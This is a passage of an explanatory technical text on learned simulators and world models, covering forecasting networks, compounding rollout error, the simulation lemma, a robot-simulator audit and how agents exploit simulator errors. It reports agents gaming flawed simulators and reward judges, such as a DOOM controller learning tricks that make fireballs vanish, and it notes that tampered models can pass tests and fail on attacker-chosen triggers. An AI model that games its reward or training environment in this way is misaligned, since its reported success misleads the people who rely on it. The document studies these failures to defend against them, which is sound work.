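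Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the version with one-hour steps, small initial differences grew rapidly, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. That growth may be partly artificial, because taking 24 times as many steps gives the network's own mistakes more chances to build up, and because the one-hour version produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. The researchers therefore don't claim that the growth is the real butterfly effect.

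They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A solver can't do this, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and tiny errors grow rapidly when the equations run in reverse. Their network still "forecast" the past usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. They attribute this to the network learning the average effect of small processes on large ones without representing the small ones, so it also avoids the errors that those processes would amplify. This helps when forecasting next week's weather, but it could do harm in a climate simulation that runs for decades, or in an ensemble whose members need to drift apart at the right speed.

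Learned forecasts can also break physical relationships between variables, such as the near balance between large-scale winds and pressure differences away from the equator. Bonavita (2024), in *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less physically consistent than a solver's and attributed part of its good scores to this. A referee in the *Peer Review File* for DeepMind's Nature paper raised a similar concern, because the ranked probability score is calculated separately for each variable at each place. An ensemble could therefore score well on wind and on pressure while pairing them wrongly. The referee also noted that the predicted storm properties never feed back into the predicted weather. After revisions, the referee considered these and other concerns mostly addressed.

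Chalumeau and colleagues tested one such pairing, the rule that cyclones with stronger winds have lower central pressure. After correcting for winds that were too weak overall, they found that FGN and operational GenCast reproduced the relationship seen in ECMWF's data. FGN learned it even though the score did not require it to. This is encouraging for cyclones, but other balances need separate tests.

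### Fast compared with what?

Surrogates for fluid flow are rarely compared with such good solvers. In their original paper, Li, Kovachki and colleagues reported that the Fourier neural operator took 0.005 seconds to compute a flow on a 256 by 256 grid, while their solver took 2.2 seconds. The network was 440 times faster, but the meaning of that figure depends on how accurate each answer is. On a grid four times coarser in both directions, the solver would have 16 times fewer cells. If its time step follows the same rule as in the heated rod, it would also need 16 times fewer steps, so it would do 256 times less work. If the coarse answer is as accurate as the network's, most of the network's speed advantage is gone.

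In *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on a fluid problem. They required a comparison to use an efficient solver for the problem and to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time. They found that 60 of the papers (79 per cent) had compared their network with a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results and that failed attempts are seldom published.

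Some of the 60 networks may still be faster than a good solver, since a weak comparison doesn't show whether they are. Before relying on a reported thousandfold speed-up, a buyer should ask how long a good solver would take to reach the same accuracy. A surrogate is most likely to be useful when users need many similar runs and can tolerate moderate errors. For example, engineers could use one to search through thousands of wing shapes, then check the final few with a solver.

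### Molecules that fall apart

In molecular simulation, the network usually replaces only part of the solver. Ordinary code moves the atoms according to Newton's laws, in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Each step requires the force on every atom. Calculating these forces with quantum mechanics is slow, so chemists train a network, called a learned force field, to predict them from the atoms' positions.

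Developers long judged such networks by their average force error on stored arrangements of atoms. In *Forces Are Not Enough* (2022), Fu, Wu and colleagues instead used the networks to simulate small molecules for 300 picoseconds, or 600,000 steps, and recorded when a bond stretched too far to be physically realistic. Simulations using several networks with small force errors broke down early. For aspirin, GemNet-T had a much smaller force error than ForceNet, but its simulations failed sooner. A small error can push the atoms into an arrangement that the training data don't cover, where the network predicts the next forces less accurately.

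Simulations can also gain or lose energy. Real forces are the slopes of an energy surface, so atoms that move round a loop and return to their starting positions have gained no energy. Some networks save time by predicting the forces without computing an energy first. These forces may not be the slopes of any energy surface, and the atoms can then gain a little energy on every loop until the molecule overheats. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti showed in *The Dark Side of the Forces* (2024) that this makes simulations unstable. A thermostat, which is code that holds the temperature steady, can remove the extra heat, but a strong one also changes how fast the molecules move.

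More recent networks do much better. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) describes eSEN, a network that a team at Meta trained first to predict forces directly, which is fast, and then to compute them from an energy. The paper proposes that every force field first be required to conserve energy in a simulation. Among networks that passed this test, lower error on stored arrangements went with better predictions of material properties, such as how well a crystal conducts heat. This relationship was much weaker among networks that failed.

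A simulation can pass this test even when its forces are wrong. If the learned energy surface has a valley where the real one has a hill, the atoms can settle there while their total energy stays constant. To find such an error, a chemist has to take arrangements of atoms from the simulation and run the quantum calculation on them.

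## How errors grow when a model runs on its own predictions

A force field with small errors can still ruin a molecular simulation because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Any rollout works this way, so a learned simulator has two kinds of error. One-step error is the gap between the predicted and true next states when the simulator starts from a true state. Rollout error is the gap after many steps, when the simulator starts from a true state and then runs on its own predictions. Developers usually train for low one-step error, even though users depend on low rollout error.

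### From one step to many

In some simulators, such as a language model that simulates a database, each step is either right or wrong. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 steps right in a 100-step run is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Raising that to about 90 per cent would require a 99.9 per cent chance at each step.

This calculation treats any mistake as fatal, which makes sense for a bank balance but not for a ball that is a millimetre out of place. For physical states, the size of the error matters, and so does what the system does to it. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error d by at most L and adds a new error of at most e:

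```
d after one more step  <=  L * d + e
d after n steps        <=  e * (1 + L + L^2 + ... + L^(n-1))
                        =  e * (L^n - 1) / (L - 1)
```

With e = 0.01 and n = 50, the bound is about 11.6 if L is 1.1 and about 0.1 if L is 0.9. If L is 1, the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Two simulators with the same one-step error can therefore have bounds that differ more than a hundredfold after 50 steps.

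Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random transitions. L can describe either the real system or the simulator, whichever gives the smaller value. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on simple systems whose stability they could set. The rollout error soon levelled off in stable systems, where disturbances die out, but grew rapidly in systems near instability. They found that the system's behaviour affected the growth more than the design or training of the network did.

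The bound can be very loose because L has to cover the worst case. Suppose two balls in the box from the first section reach the floor one step apart. For a moment their heights almost match, but one moves up at 2.5 metres per second and the other down at 3.1. L is therefore enormous at the floor, and the formula predicts a very large error. One step later the second ball bounces too, and the velocities nearly match again.

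### The simulation lemma

Someone who tests a policy in a simulator wants to know how far its simulated score could be from its real score. Suppose the policy earns a known reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its value is the expected sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by gᵗ, counting steps from 0. For g = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 1/(1 − g) = 100.

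For random transitions, we can measure one-step error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a robot has a 2.0 per cent chance of falling at the next step, and the simulator gives 2.1 per cent but otherwise matches reality, the total variation is 0.001.

The simulation lemma (2002) states that if this error is at most e in every state, the simulator misjudges the policy's value by at most g·e/(1 − g)², where g is the discount factor. For g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100.

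To derive it, write V(s) for the policy's true value from state s, W(s) for its value in the simulator, and D for the largest gap between V and W in any state. Each value equals the immediate reward plus g times the average value of the next state:

```
V(s) = r(s) + g * (average of V over real next states)
W(s) = r(s) + g * (average of W over simulated next states)
```

The rewards cancel when we subtract. To get from the first average to the second, we can replace V with W, which changes the average by at most D. We can then replace the real next states with the simulated ones. This moves at most e of the probability, and W lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g), so the average changes by at most e/(1 − g). Therefore:

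```
D            <=  g * D + g * e / (1 - g)
D * (1 - g)  <=  g * e / (1 - g)
D            <=  g * e / (1 - g)^2
```

The factor 1/(1 − g) appears twice because a wrong transition can wipe out all future reward and can happen at any step. The bound therefore grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. With g = 0.999 and the same e, it is 999 out of a possible 1,000, which rules out almost nothing.

Part of this is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation counts another e of misplaced probability at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. Their exact worst case is 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)), which gives 9.0 instead of 9.9 in the first example. For g = 0.99 and e = 0.02, the old lemma gives 198, even though the maximum possible error is 100, and the new bound gives 66.

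Even the exact bound describes an unusually bad case, in which the real system gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the simulator risks falling at each step into a state with no reward and no exit. In most systems, errors do less harm. A robot that stumbles in simulation may recover, and many errors don't affect the reward at all.

The lemma also uses the largest error in any state. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. Errors in other states don't affect this bound, but a low average error on the training data guarantees little if the policy visits states outside that data.

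Total variation is a poor measure of error for a simulator without randomness. If the simulator puts the ball a millimetre from its true position, the total variation is 1, the same as for an error of a metre, because the two predictions share no outcome. Asadi and colleagues therefore measure the distance between predictions.

### Ways to slow the growth

A developer can try to reduce e, L or n, the three numbers in the second calculation. More data and better networks reduce e. Reducing L requires teaching the network to correct its own errors. It never sees those errors in ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, which supplies the true previous state at every step.

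Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, train on the model's own rollouts instead. Their network for a walking robot learns as follows:

1. It reads 32 recorded steps and predicts the next observation.
2. Code adds this prediction to the history, in place of the recorded observation.
3. The network predicts again from the altered history and the next recorded action, until it has made eight predictions.
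4. Training compares all eight with the recording and adjusts the weights to reduce the combined error.

Suppose a network for the ball predicts a speed that is slightly too high. Under teacher forcing, it gets the correct speed at the next step. In rollout training, it has to continue from the wrong speed, and the loss also includes the errors that follow. Rollout training is slower because the eight predictions have to run one after another. *SkipWorld* (2026) applies the same method to a navigation model that predicts compressed internal states.

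Adding random noise to the inputs, as GameNGen's developers did, takes less computation because it needs no rollout, but the noise may not resemble the mistakes the network makes. Some developers store a model's past errors and add them to clean inputs. *SurgVista* (2026), which describes a simulator of surgical video, objects that these stored errors come from other examples or outdated versions of the network. Its method runs the current network for one step to find out how it distorts each example.

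Another approach avoids feeding predictions back into the model. Asadi, Kim and colleagues trained a model to take a whole sequence of actions and predict the outcome directly (*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, 2019). But for linear systems, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues showed mathematically that one-step training gives the lowest long-range error when the observations include the full state and there is enough data, partly because it requires estimating fewer numbers (*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, 2026). Direct multi-step prediction can be more accurate when the observation omits part of the state, as a photograph of the ball omits its speed.

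The last option is to shorten the rollout. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start many short rollouts from states recorded in the real environment, instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task. A policy can then practise late stages of the task without the model predicting everything before them. Under their first error bound, the best rollout length was zero steps, which would mean never using the model. They then measured the model's error and found that it grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. When they included this measured growth in the bound, short rollouts were worthwhile.

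All these methods help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that none eliminates the problem. Long rollouts remain especially fragile where contacts cause sudden changes or where more than one future is possible.

### When better predictions don't give better control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate model often doesn't lead to better decisions. They call this "objective mismatch" because the model is trained to predict accurately but then used to earn reward, which is a different goal.

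"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" reports tests on 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. The tests compared each model's accuracy on recorded transitions with the reward a controller earned by planning with it. Accuracy and reward rose together to some extent on recordings of expert control, but showed no clear relationship on data that covered the whole range of states. In a further test, changing only the last layer of one cart model cut the controller's reward from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy score slightly improved.

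A controller uses a model's predictions to choose between plans, so errors matter when they change which plan scores best. If the model's scores are all off by the same amount, the controller still picks the right plan, but if the model is exact for every plan except one that it wrongly scores as the best, the controller picks that one. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) adds that the plans under consideration generally lead to states outside the training data, where average error on recorded data is a poor guide to the model's accuracy.

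In more recent models too, lowering one-step error does not always improve planning. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, gave an existing JEPA model more training and tested it repeatedly. On a task that involves pushing a block, the first extra round of training cut the one-step error by 32 per cent and raised the success rate from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. Four more rounds cut the error by another 11 per cent, but success hardly changed. Success also stopped rising where training data were sparse, even though it was lower there and had more room to improve. On a navigation task, a 93 per cent cut in error did not measurably raise the success rate. The tests couldn't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they may have missed small benefits.

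Training a language agent to predict its environment's replies can make it better at tasks, but the improvement may not all come from accurate prediction. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports a control experiment that trained agents on mismatched replies. These agents predicted much less accurately but kept a substantial part of the improvement.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers repeat the mistake when they judge simulators mainly by image and video quality. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proposed solutions, many of which bring the eventual task into the model's training. One early method gave more weight to errors near the best course of action. It helped when data were scarce, but the developer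 had to already know the best course.

### An audit of a robot simulator

In November 2026, Singh, an independent researcher, tested these ideas on the Robotic World Model, the simulator that Li, Krause and Hutter trained on its own eight-step rollouts. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) covers the version for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The network predicts 45 numbers, such as the body's speed and the angle of each joint, 50 times a second. Policies train in rollouts of 100 steps, or 2 seconds, and the developers' released test code runs for 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds.

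Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and training calculations matched the released code exactly. The only released recording contains ten 20-second episodes. Singh trained models on eight episodes and tested them on the other two, doing this five times so that every episode was used for testing once. This gave 20 independent test runs. Singh fixed the decision rules for the main tests before taking the measurements, although only Singh's own records show the dates.

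Singh's audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground, all in simulation. The rebuilt models trained on about 8,000 transitions, compared with the 6 million that Li and colleagues report, so training at full scale might give different results.

The comparison between teacher forcing and rollout training supported the developers' main claim. The rollout-trained models were more accurate at 368 steps on all ten episodes, but the teacher-forced models were slightly better one step ahead. The table shows both results and the effect of compressing the rollout-trained and other rebuilt models. "Skill kept" is the share of a model's advantage over a no-change forecast that remains after compression.

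| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced error divided by rollout-trained error | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill kept with weights rounded to 8 bits | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97% | 95% |
| Skill kept with 30% of weights removed | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |
| Skill kept with 30% removed, then more training | 102% | 101% | 102% | 104% |

After two seconds, when the robot had travelled 1.5 metres, the teacher-forced models misplaced it by 0.84 metres and the rollout-trained models by 0.51 metres. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error, 0.45 metres. By the 7.4-second mark, the rollout-trained models were more accurate than that assumption.

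To explain the reversal, Singh started pairs of rollouts from almost identical internal states and measured how fast they separated. The gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second in models trained to predict one step ahead, and shrank at 0.43 per second in models trained on eight-step rollouts. These rates correspond to typical L values of about 1.012 and 0.991 per step. Over 368 steps at those rates, a small disturbance would grow about 90-fold in the first case and shrink to 4 per cent of its size in the second.

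The developers' released model is an exception because it amplifies small disturbances but still predicts well. It was trained on far more data, so its one-step errors may be small enough to offset the amplification. Its training data may also have included the test episodes. Singh found the reversal in two other types of network, but in a third, teacher forcing was no worse at 100 steps.

Testing only one step ahead can miss much of the damage from pruning. With 30 per cent of their weights removed, the models kept 90 per cent of their skill at one step but only 39 per cent at the two-second horizon used in policy training. By 7.4 seconds they were worse than a forecast that nothing changes. A little more training repaired the damage. Rounding weights to 8 bits was nearly harmless in the rebuilt models but tripled the released model's error at 100 steps.

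A follow-up to the Robotic World Model estimates its own uncertainty by making five predictions with separate output layers and measuring how much they disagree. Policy training subtracts this disagreement from the reward. Singh's earlier preprint, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), reports tests of this estimate. At 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the errors perfectly. But the true outcome lay within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate.

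The five predictions agree too closely because the networks that make them share 89 per cent of their weights. The code also averages the predictions after each step and continues from the average, so differences between them can't build up as real errors do. When Singh let each prediction continue separately, coverage rose to 33 per cent. To cover 68 per cent of outcomes, the original uncertainty estimate would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. A correction chosen for one-step predictions would therefore be far too small for a 100-step rollout.

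Singh then tested whether accurate simulators produce policies that walk. For this test, Singh built a separate physics model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, so the model was good enough for testing walking. Singh trained the released simulator further on data from the physics model and saved 18 copies at different stages of training. Singh trained two or three new policies inside each copy and scored how well they followed walking commands in the physics model.

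All 18 copies predicted the new physics better than the released simulator at one and eight steps, but 13 of them produced failing policies. Most of these policies fell in more than half of their episodes. At the original learning rate, 20 small adjustments to the weights were enough to produce a failing policy.

Rollout error may again be part of the explanation, because only 2 of the 18 copies were more accurate at 100 steps. But error at 100 steps didn't clearly predict walking scores either (rank correlation 0.16, 95 per cent interval −0.34 to 0.65). In another experiment, Singh trained a simulator from scratch on 6 million transitions from the physics model. The version trained longest was more accurate than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps, yet the developers' walking policy fell in 39 per cent of episodes in that version and in none in the released simulator.

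These robot tests are less conclusive than the prediction tests. The 18 copies all come from one simulator, and Singh deliberately chose many of them near the point where policies stopped walking. The policies also had little training, and even those trained in the released simulator fell in about a third of episodes. Li and colleagues report that their own policies worked on the real ANYmal D, but the audit didn't test any policies on the real robot.

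The best predictor of how well newly trained policies walked was a test that ran the developers' trusted policy inside each simulator. The test measured how well that policy followed commands and how much the five predictions disagreed while it walked. Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the new policies' walking scores. This was a secondary result, and the test may only measure how much each copy differed from the simulator where the trusted policy learned to walk. The test also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

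## What happens when an agent is trained inside a learned simulator

An agent that trains inside a learned simulator tries many actions and keeps those with the highest predicted reward, including some that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them. Researchers call this model exploitation.

A simulator's errors can raise or lower a fixed policy's score. During training, however, the agent drops actions that the simulator underrates and repeats those it overrates, so the remaining errors mostly raise the agent's score. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes this selection effect from the ordinary case of an agent reaching an unfamiliar state.

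### Why the best prediction is usually too high

Suppose an agent can choose between ten plans, each actually worth 50 points. The simulator's score for each plan is independently equally likely to be 10 points too low or 10 points too high, so its average error is zero. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, which is 60 unless all ten scores are too low, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. The agent therefore almost always expects 60 points and gets 50. With only two plans, the highest score would average 55, so comparing more plans makes the overestimate worse.

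The agent may also choose a worse plan. Suppose we add an eleventh plan that is really worth 55 points, and the simulator scores it correctly. The agent will reject it in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, because in those cases at least one of the other plans scores 60.

A learned simulator's errors usually follow a pattern, so once an agent finds one that raises its reward, it can exploit it in every rollout. For example, an agent trained in an online shop simulated by a language model could come to rely on the model always omitting a particular state change.

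### Monsters that never fire

Ha and Schmidhuber described the classic case in *World Models*, their 2018 paper. They used a DOOM scenario in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. They trained an agent as follows:

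1. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random.
2. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. They trained a small controller, with 1,088 weights, entirely on the second network's predictions, which they called a dream. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of weights and moved towards those that survived longest.
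5. They ran the finished controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick exists in the real game. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller's input included the second network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

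They then varied the dream's randomness. The second network assigns probabilities to a range of possible next steps, and a setting called temperature controls how often the dream departs from the most likely ones.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
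| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because the learned simulator could no longer produce the outcome in which a fireball forms. The controller got an almost perfect score there without learning to dodge, and then did slightly worse than random play in the real game.

More randomness brought the fireballs back, so the controller had something to learn from. It also made the tricks unreliable, because the same movement no longer always had the same effect in the dream. With the randomness set to 1.15, the dream was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the dream was too hard for the controller to learn well.

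A developer who looked only at the dream scores would have chosen 0.10, the worst of the five settings. Ha and Schmidhuber had to run the controllers in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best.

### Actions missing from the recordings

Random play was enough to train the DOOM simulator because the task was simple. Robot recordings are usually more selective. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, point out that developers train robot video models almost entirely on human demonstrations recorded for imitation learning. Most demonstrations show a person completing the task. A policy in training may instead close the gripper too early or push a cup over. The model has few examples of what follows such mistakes, so its predictions lean towards success.

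Recordings contain the consequences of actions chosen by the person or policy that collected them, but training a new policy requires predictions about other actions. This mismatch is called the coverage gap. More recordings of the same behaviour don't close it, however varied the images are. In Singh's audit of the ANYmal robot simulator, for instance, the recordings contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes, but the policies trained in them fell in every test.

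Yin and colleagues narrow the gap by letting a robot play without supervision for up to eight hours at a time. One model proposes a task based on the scene, such as pushing an object forward, and a robot policy attempts it. Small changes in the task's wording lead to very different attempts, many of which fail.

Video models trained on six hours of play data predicted missed grasps more accurately than models trained on six hours of demonstrations, with scores of 0.066 and 0.080 on a standard measure of image error. For successful grasps, the errors were almost equal, at 0.082 and 0.084. Training inside a model built from play data improved a policy's success rate on the real robot by up to 65 per cent.

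*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a video model that generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target, even though developers had fine-tuned it only on successful demonstrations. This is encouraging, but a simulator used for training also has to generate failures for the same actions that fail on the real robot.

### Short rollouts from real states

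Janner and colleagues start many short rollouts from recorded states, which limits the growth of errors. This also limits exploitation, because the agent has only a few steps to reach a situation that the simulator gets wrong.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, adapted the idea to robot arms. For each task, they identified roughly when the starting policy tends to fail and began some rollouts from recorded frames just before that point. When they removed these rollouts, the average success rate on two sets of simulated tasks fell from 82.5 to 79.7 per cent.

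Short rollouts work only if someone has recorded the important states and the simulator is accurate for the first few steps after them. If the simulator shows a successful grasp whenever the gripper comes near a cup, an agent can exploit the error in a single step. The developer also needs an estimate of the reward that would come after the rollout ends, and the agent can exploit errors in that estimate too.

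### Penalties for disagreement

Another defence is to make training pessimistic about predictions that look unreliable. Developers often use an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights, and subtract the networks' disagreement from the reward:

```
training reward = predicted reward - k * disagreement
```

Suppose a plan's score is its predicted reward minus k times its disagreement. A familiar plan has a predicted reward of 50 and a disagreement of 2, while an unfamiliar plan has a predicted reward of 60 and a disagreement of 15. With k = 1, the familiar plan wins by 48 to 45. With k = 0.5, the unfamiliar plan wins by 52.5 to 49. The penalty has to be large enough to reject plans whose predicted rewards are unreliable, but a very large one also rules out unfamiliar plans that would work.

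The method assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong. If the recordings they were all trained on contain no missed grasps, they may all predict that every grasp succeeds, which makes the penalty close to zero. The ANYmal simulator has a milder form of this problem, since Singh found that the disagreement among its networks greatly understates its errors.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists two established methods that train conservatively, MOPO and COMBO. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. COMBO's developers found that uncertainty estimates were sometimes unreliable enough to harm performance, so COMBO instead lowers the estimated value of simulated situations that lie outside the data.

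*HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to video models. It uses an extra network to detect hallucinated stretches of video, where the generated events don't match what the actions would really cause. It then reduces the influence of those stretches on training. This defence depends on whether the detector can identify the errors the agent exploits.

### Returning to the real system

*World Models* already proposed a more direct remedy for harder tasks. Developers run the trained agent in the real environment, record what happens, retrain the simulator on the new recordings and then train the agent again. If the agent has learned a trick that works only in the simulator, the new recordings show what the trick does in the real environment.

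Jiang and colleagues measured how much this helps in LIBERO, a hand-written robot simulator that served as the real environment. They counted each recorded attempt at a task as one run.

| Data used to train the video model | Average success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved policy | 82.5% |

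The same number of extra runs helped about four times as much when they came from the improved policy. Before the update, the policy's success rate inside the video model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind, but the two were closer afterward. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another system, World-VLA-Loop, that retrains its simulator in this way because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only a changed policy reaches.

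In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits. They trained policies that earned falsely high rewards through errors in the video model or in the network that calculated rewards. They then ran those policies on the real robot and retrained the model on the results. People also explored the simulator through a virtual-reality headset to find places where it behaved wrongly.

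For a humanoid robot that had to lift a box, seven rounds of targeted data collection supplied 4.4 of the model's 20.9 hours of training data. This method requires a system on which a bad policy can run safely, so it would be a poor choice for a live bank account or an industrial plant.

### Robots trained inside video models

Despite these problems, training inside video models has improved policies on real robots. Amigo and colleagues trained policies from scratch, without demonstrations to copy, for a robot arm, a four-legged robot and the humanoid. The policies then ran on the real machines without further training.

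Other researchers start with a policy that has learned from demonstrations and improve it inside the simulator. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first ran such a policy 80 times on each of four tasks, so that their recordings included failures. The video model then generated video of what would follow from the recorded actions. A second network, the critic, learned to distinguish the generated videos from the recordings, and they trained the video model to reduce the differences. The critic compared internal numbers from the video network V-JEPA 2 instead of pixels, because a missed grasp may change only a small part of the picture.

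The table compares success rates on real robots. For the simpler simulator, Jiang and colleagues used an earlier method called WMPO, and Liu and colleagues used their video model without the critic's training.

| Robot | Starting policy | Trained in the simpler simulator | Trained with the new method | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda arm (Jiang) | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% | 90 |
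| AgileX Piper arm (Jiang) | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% | 90 |
| AgileX two-armed robot (Liu) | 31.0% | 39.0% | 51.0% | 200 |

Even the simpler simulators helped, so a simulator can have errors and still be useful. The new methods' lead is clear on the Franka arm. It is fairly convincing on the two-armed robot, although half of the attempts there still failed. On the Piper, the lead could be due to chance because there were only 90 trials.

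A learned simulator can also help an agent learn more from limited real experience. On the LIBERO benchmark, Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 runs per set of tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on those runs raised average success from 40.5 to 44.6 per cent. Training a video model on the runs and then training the agent inside it raised average success to 69.5 per cent.

False contacts are a particular danger when an agent is trained inside a learned simulator. Liu and colleagues note that an object in a generated video may snap into the gripper before the gripper touches it. The policy then receives an image of a successful grasp and starts to carry an object that a real robot would have left on the table.

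An agent can receive the wrong reward even when the generated video is accurate. A video model doesn't output whether the task succeeded, so developers usually have another network judge the frames. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that one such judge, GPT-4o, sometimes gave high scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. RoboWorld uses these scores to test policies, but a policy trained on them could be rewarded for doing nothing.

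Liu and colleagues checked their rewards by replaying actions from the video models in LIBERO. They scored how well the video models and LIBERO agreed about which attempts succeeded, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. Their model scored 70 at the start of policy training and 86 after 50 rounds, while the version without the critic's training rose from 63 to 80. Agreement should have fallen if the policies had come to rely mainly on false successes, so this is good evidence that exploitation didn't take over, though it covers only one task and one training run.

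Liu and colleagues kept the video model fixed while the policy trained, and they warn that the policy may eventually reach states outside the model's data. In a separate test, they moved a bowl beyond the range of positions in the recordings. A fixed policy's success rate in LIBERO fell from 68 per cent to zero, but the video model still predicted 36 per cent without the critic's training and 4 per cent with it.

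*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) concludes that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for training them. Ranking uses the simulator only to evaluate a few existing policies, whereas training can produce a new policy that depends on the simulator's errors.

### Accidents and attacks

Model exploitation can happen without anyone intending harm. Incomplete data or imperfect training leaves errors in the simulator, and the agent can exploit them simply by maximising the reward it receives. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes such accidental failures from attacks, in which someone deliberately manipulates the training data, the observations or another part of the system.

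A robot trained in a learned simulator may collide with an obstacle because the simulator had no recordings of similar obstacles, or because someone tampered with its recordings. The collision can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, investigators need records of the data, the simulator's predictions and the actions the robot carried out.

More varied recordings and better uncertainty estimates make accidental errors less likely, but they may not stop an attacker who knows about them and can look for a way around them. An altered model may behave normally in ordinary tests and fail only under conditions the attacker chose. Developers therefore also need to control who can change the data and the model, and to test their defences against someone trying to defeat them.

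Both kinds of fault remain in the policy after training, even if the simulator is no longer used. A deployed robot can still have habits it learned from the simulator's false predictions.

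## Testing a simulator's predictions against ground truth

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's predictions match the ground truth. It depends on the intended use, as validation does, and on how the match is measured. For the ball in the box, a tester can check the claim "within 5 centimetres after one second, for drops of up to a metre", whereas "realistic" is too vague to check.

### What the common scores miss

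Most papers on video simulators report how similar the generated frames are to real ones. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which GameNGen's developers used, is calculated from the average squared difference between matching pixels, and a higher value means a closer match. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images. LPIPS measures the difference between the activations the two images produce in a trained network, so a lower value means a closer match.

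Suppose a camera films a ball that falls from rest at a height of 80 centimetres. Each frame is 100 by 100 pixels, with one pixel per centimetre, and the ball covers 12 white pixels on a black background. Two simulators each generate a video of the fall, A and B. Both videos show the ball 20 centimetres too far to the right, but it falls with the correct acceleration in A and about half that acceleration in B.

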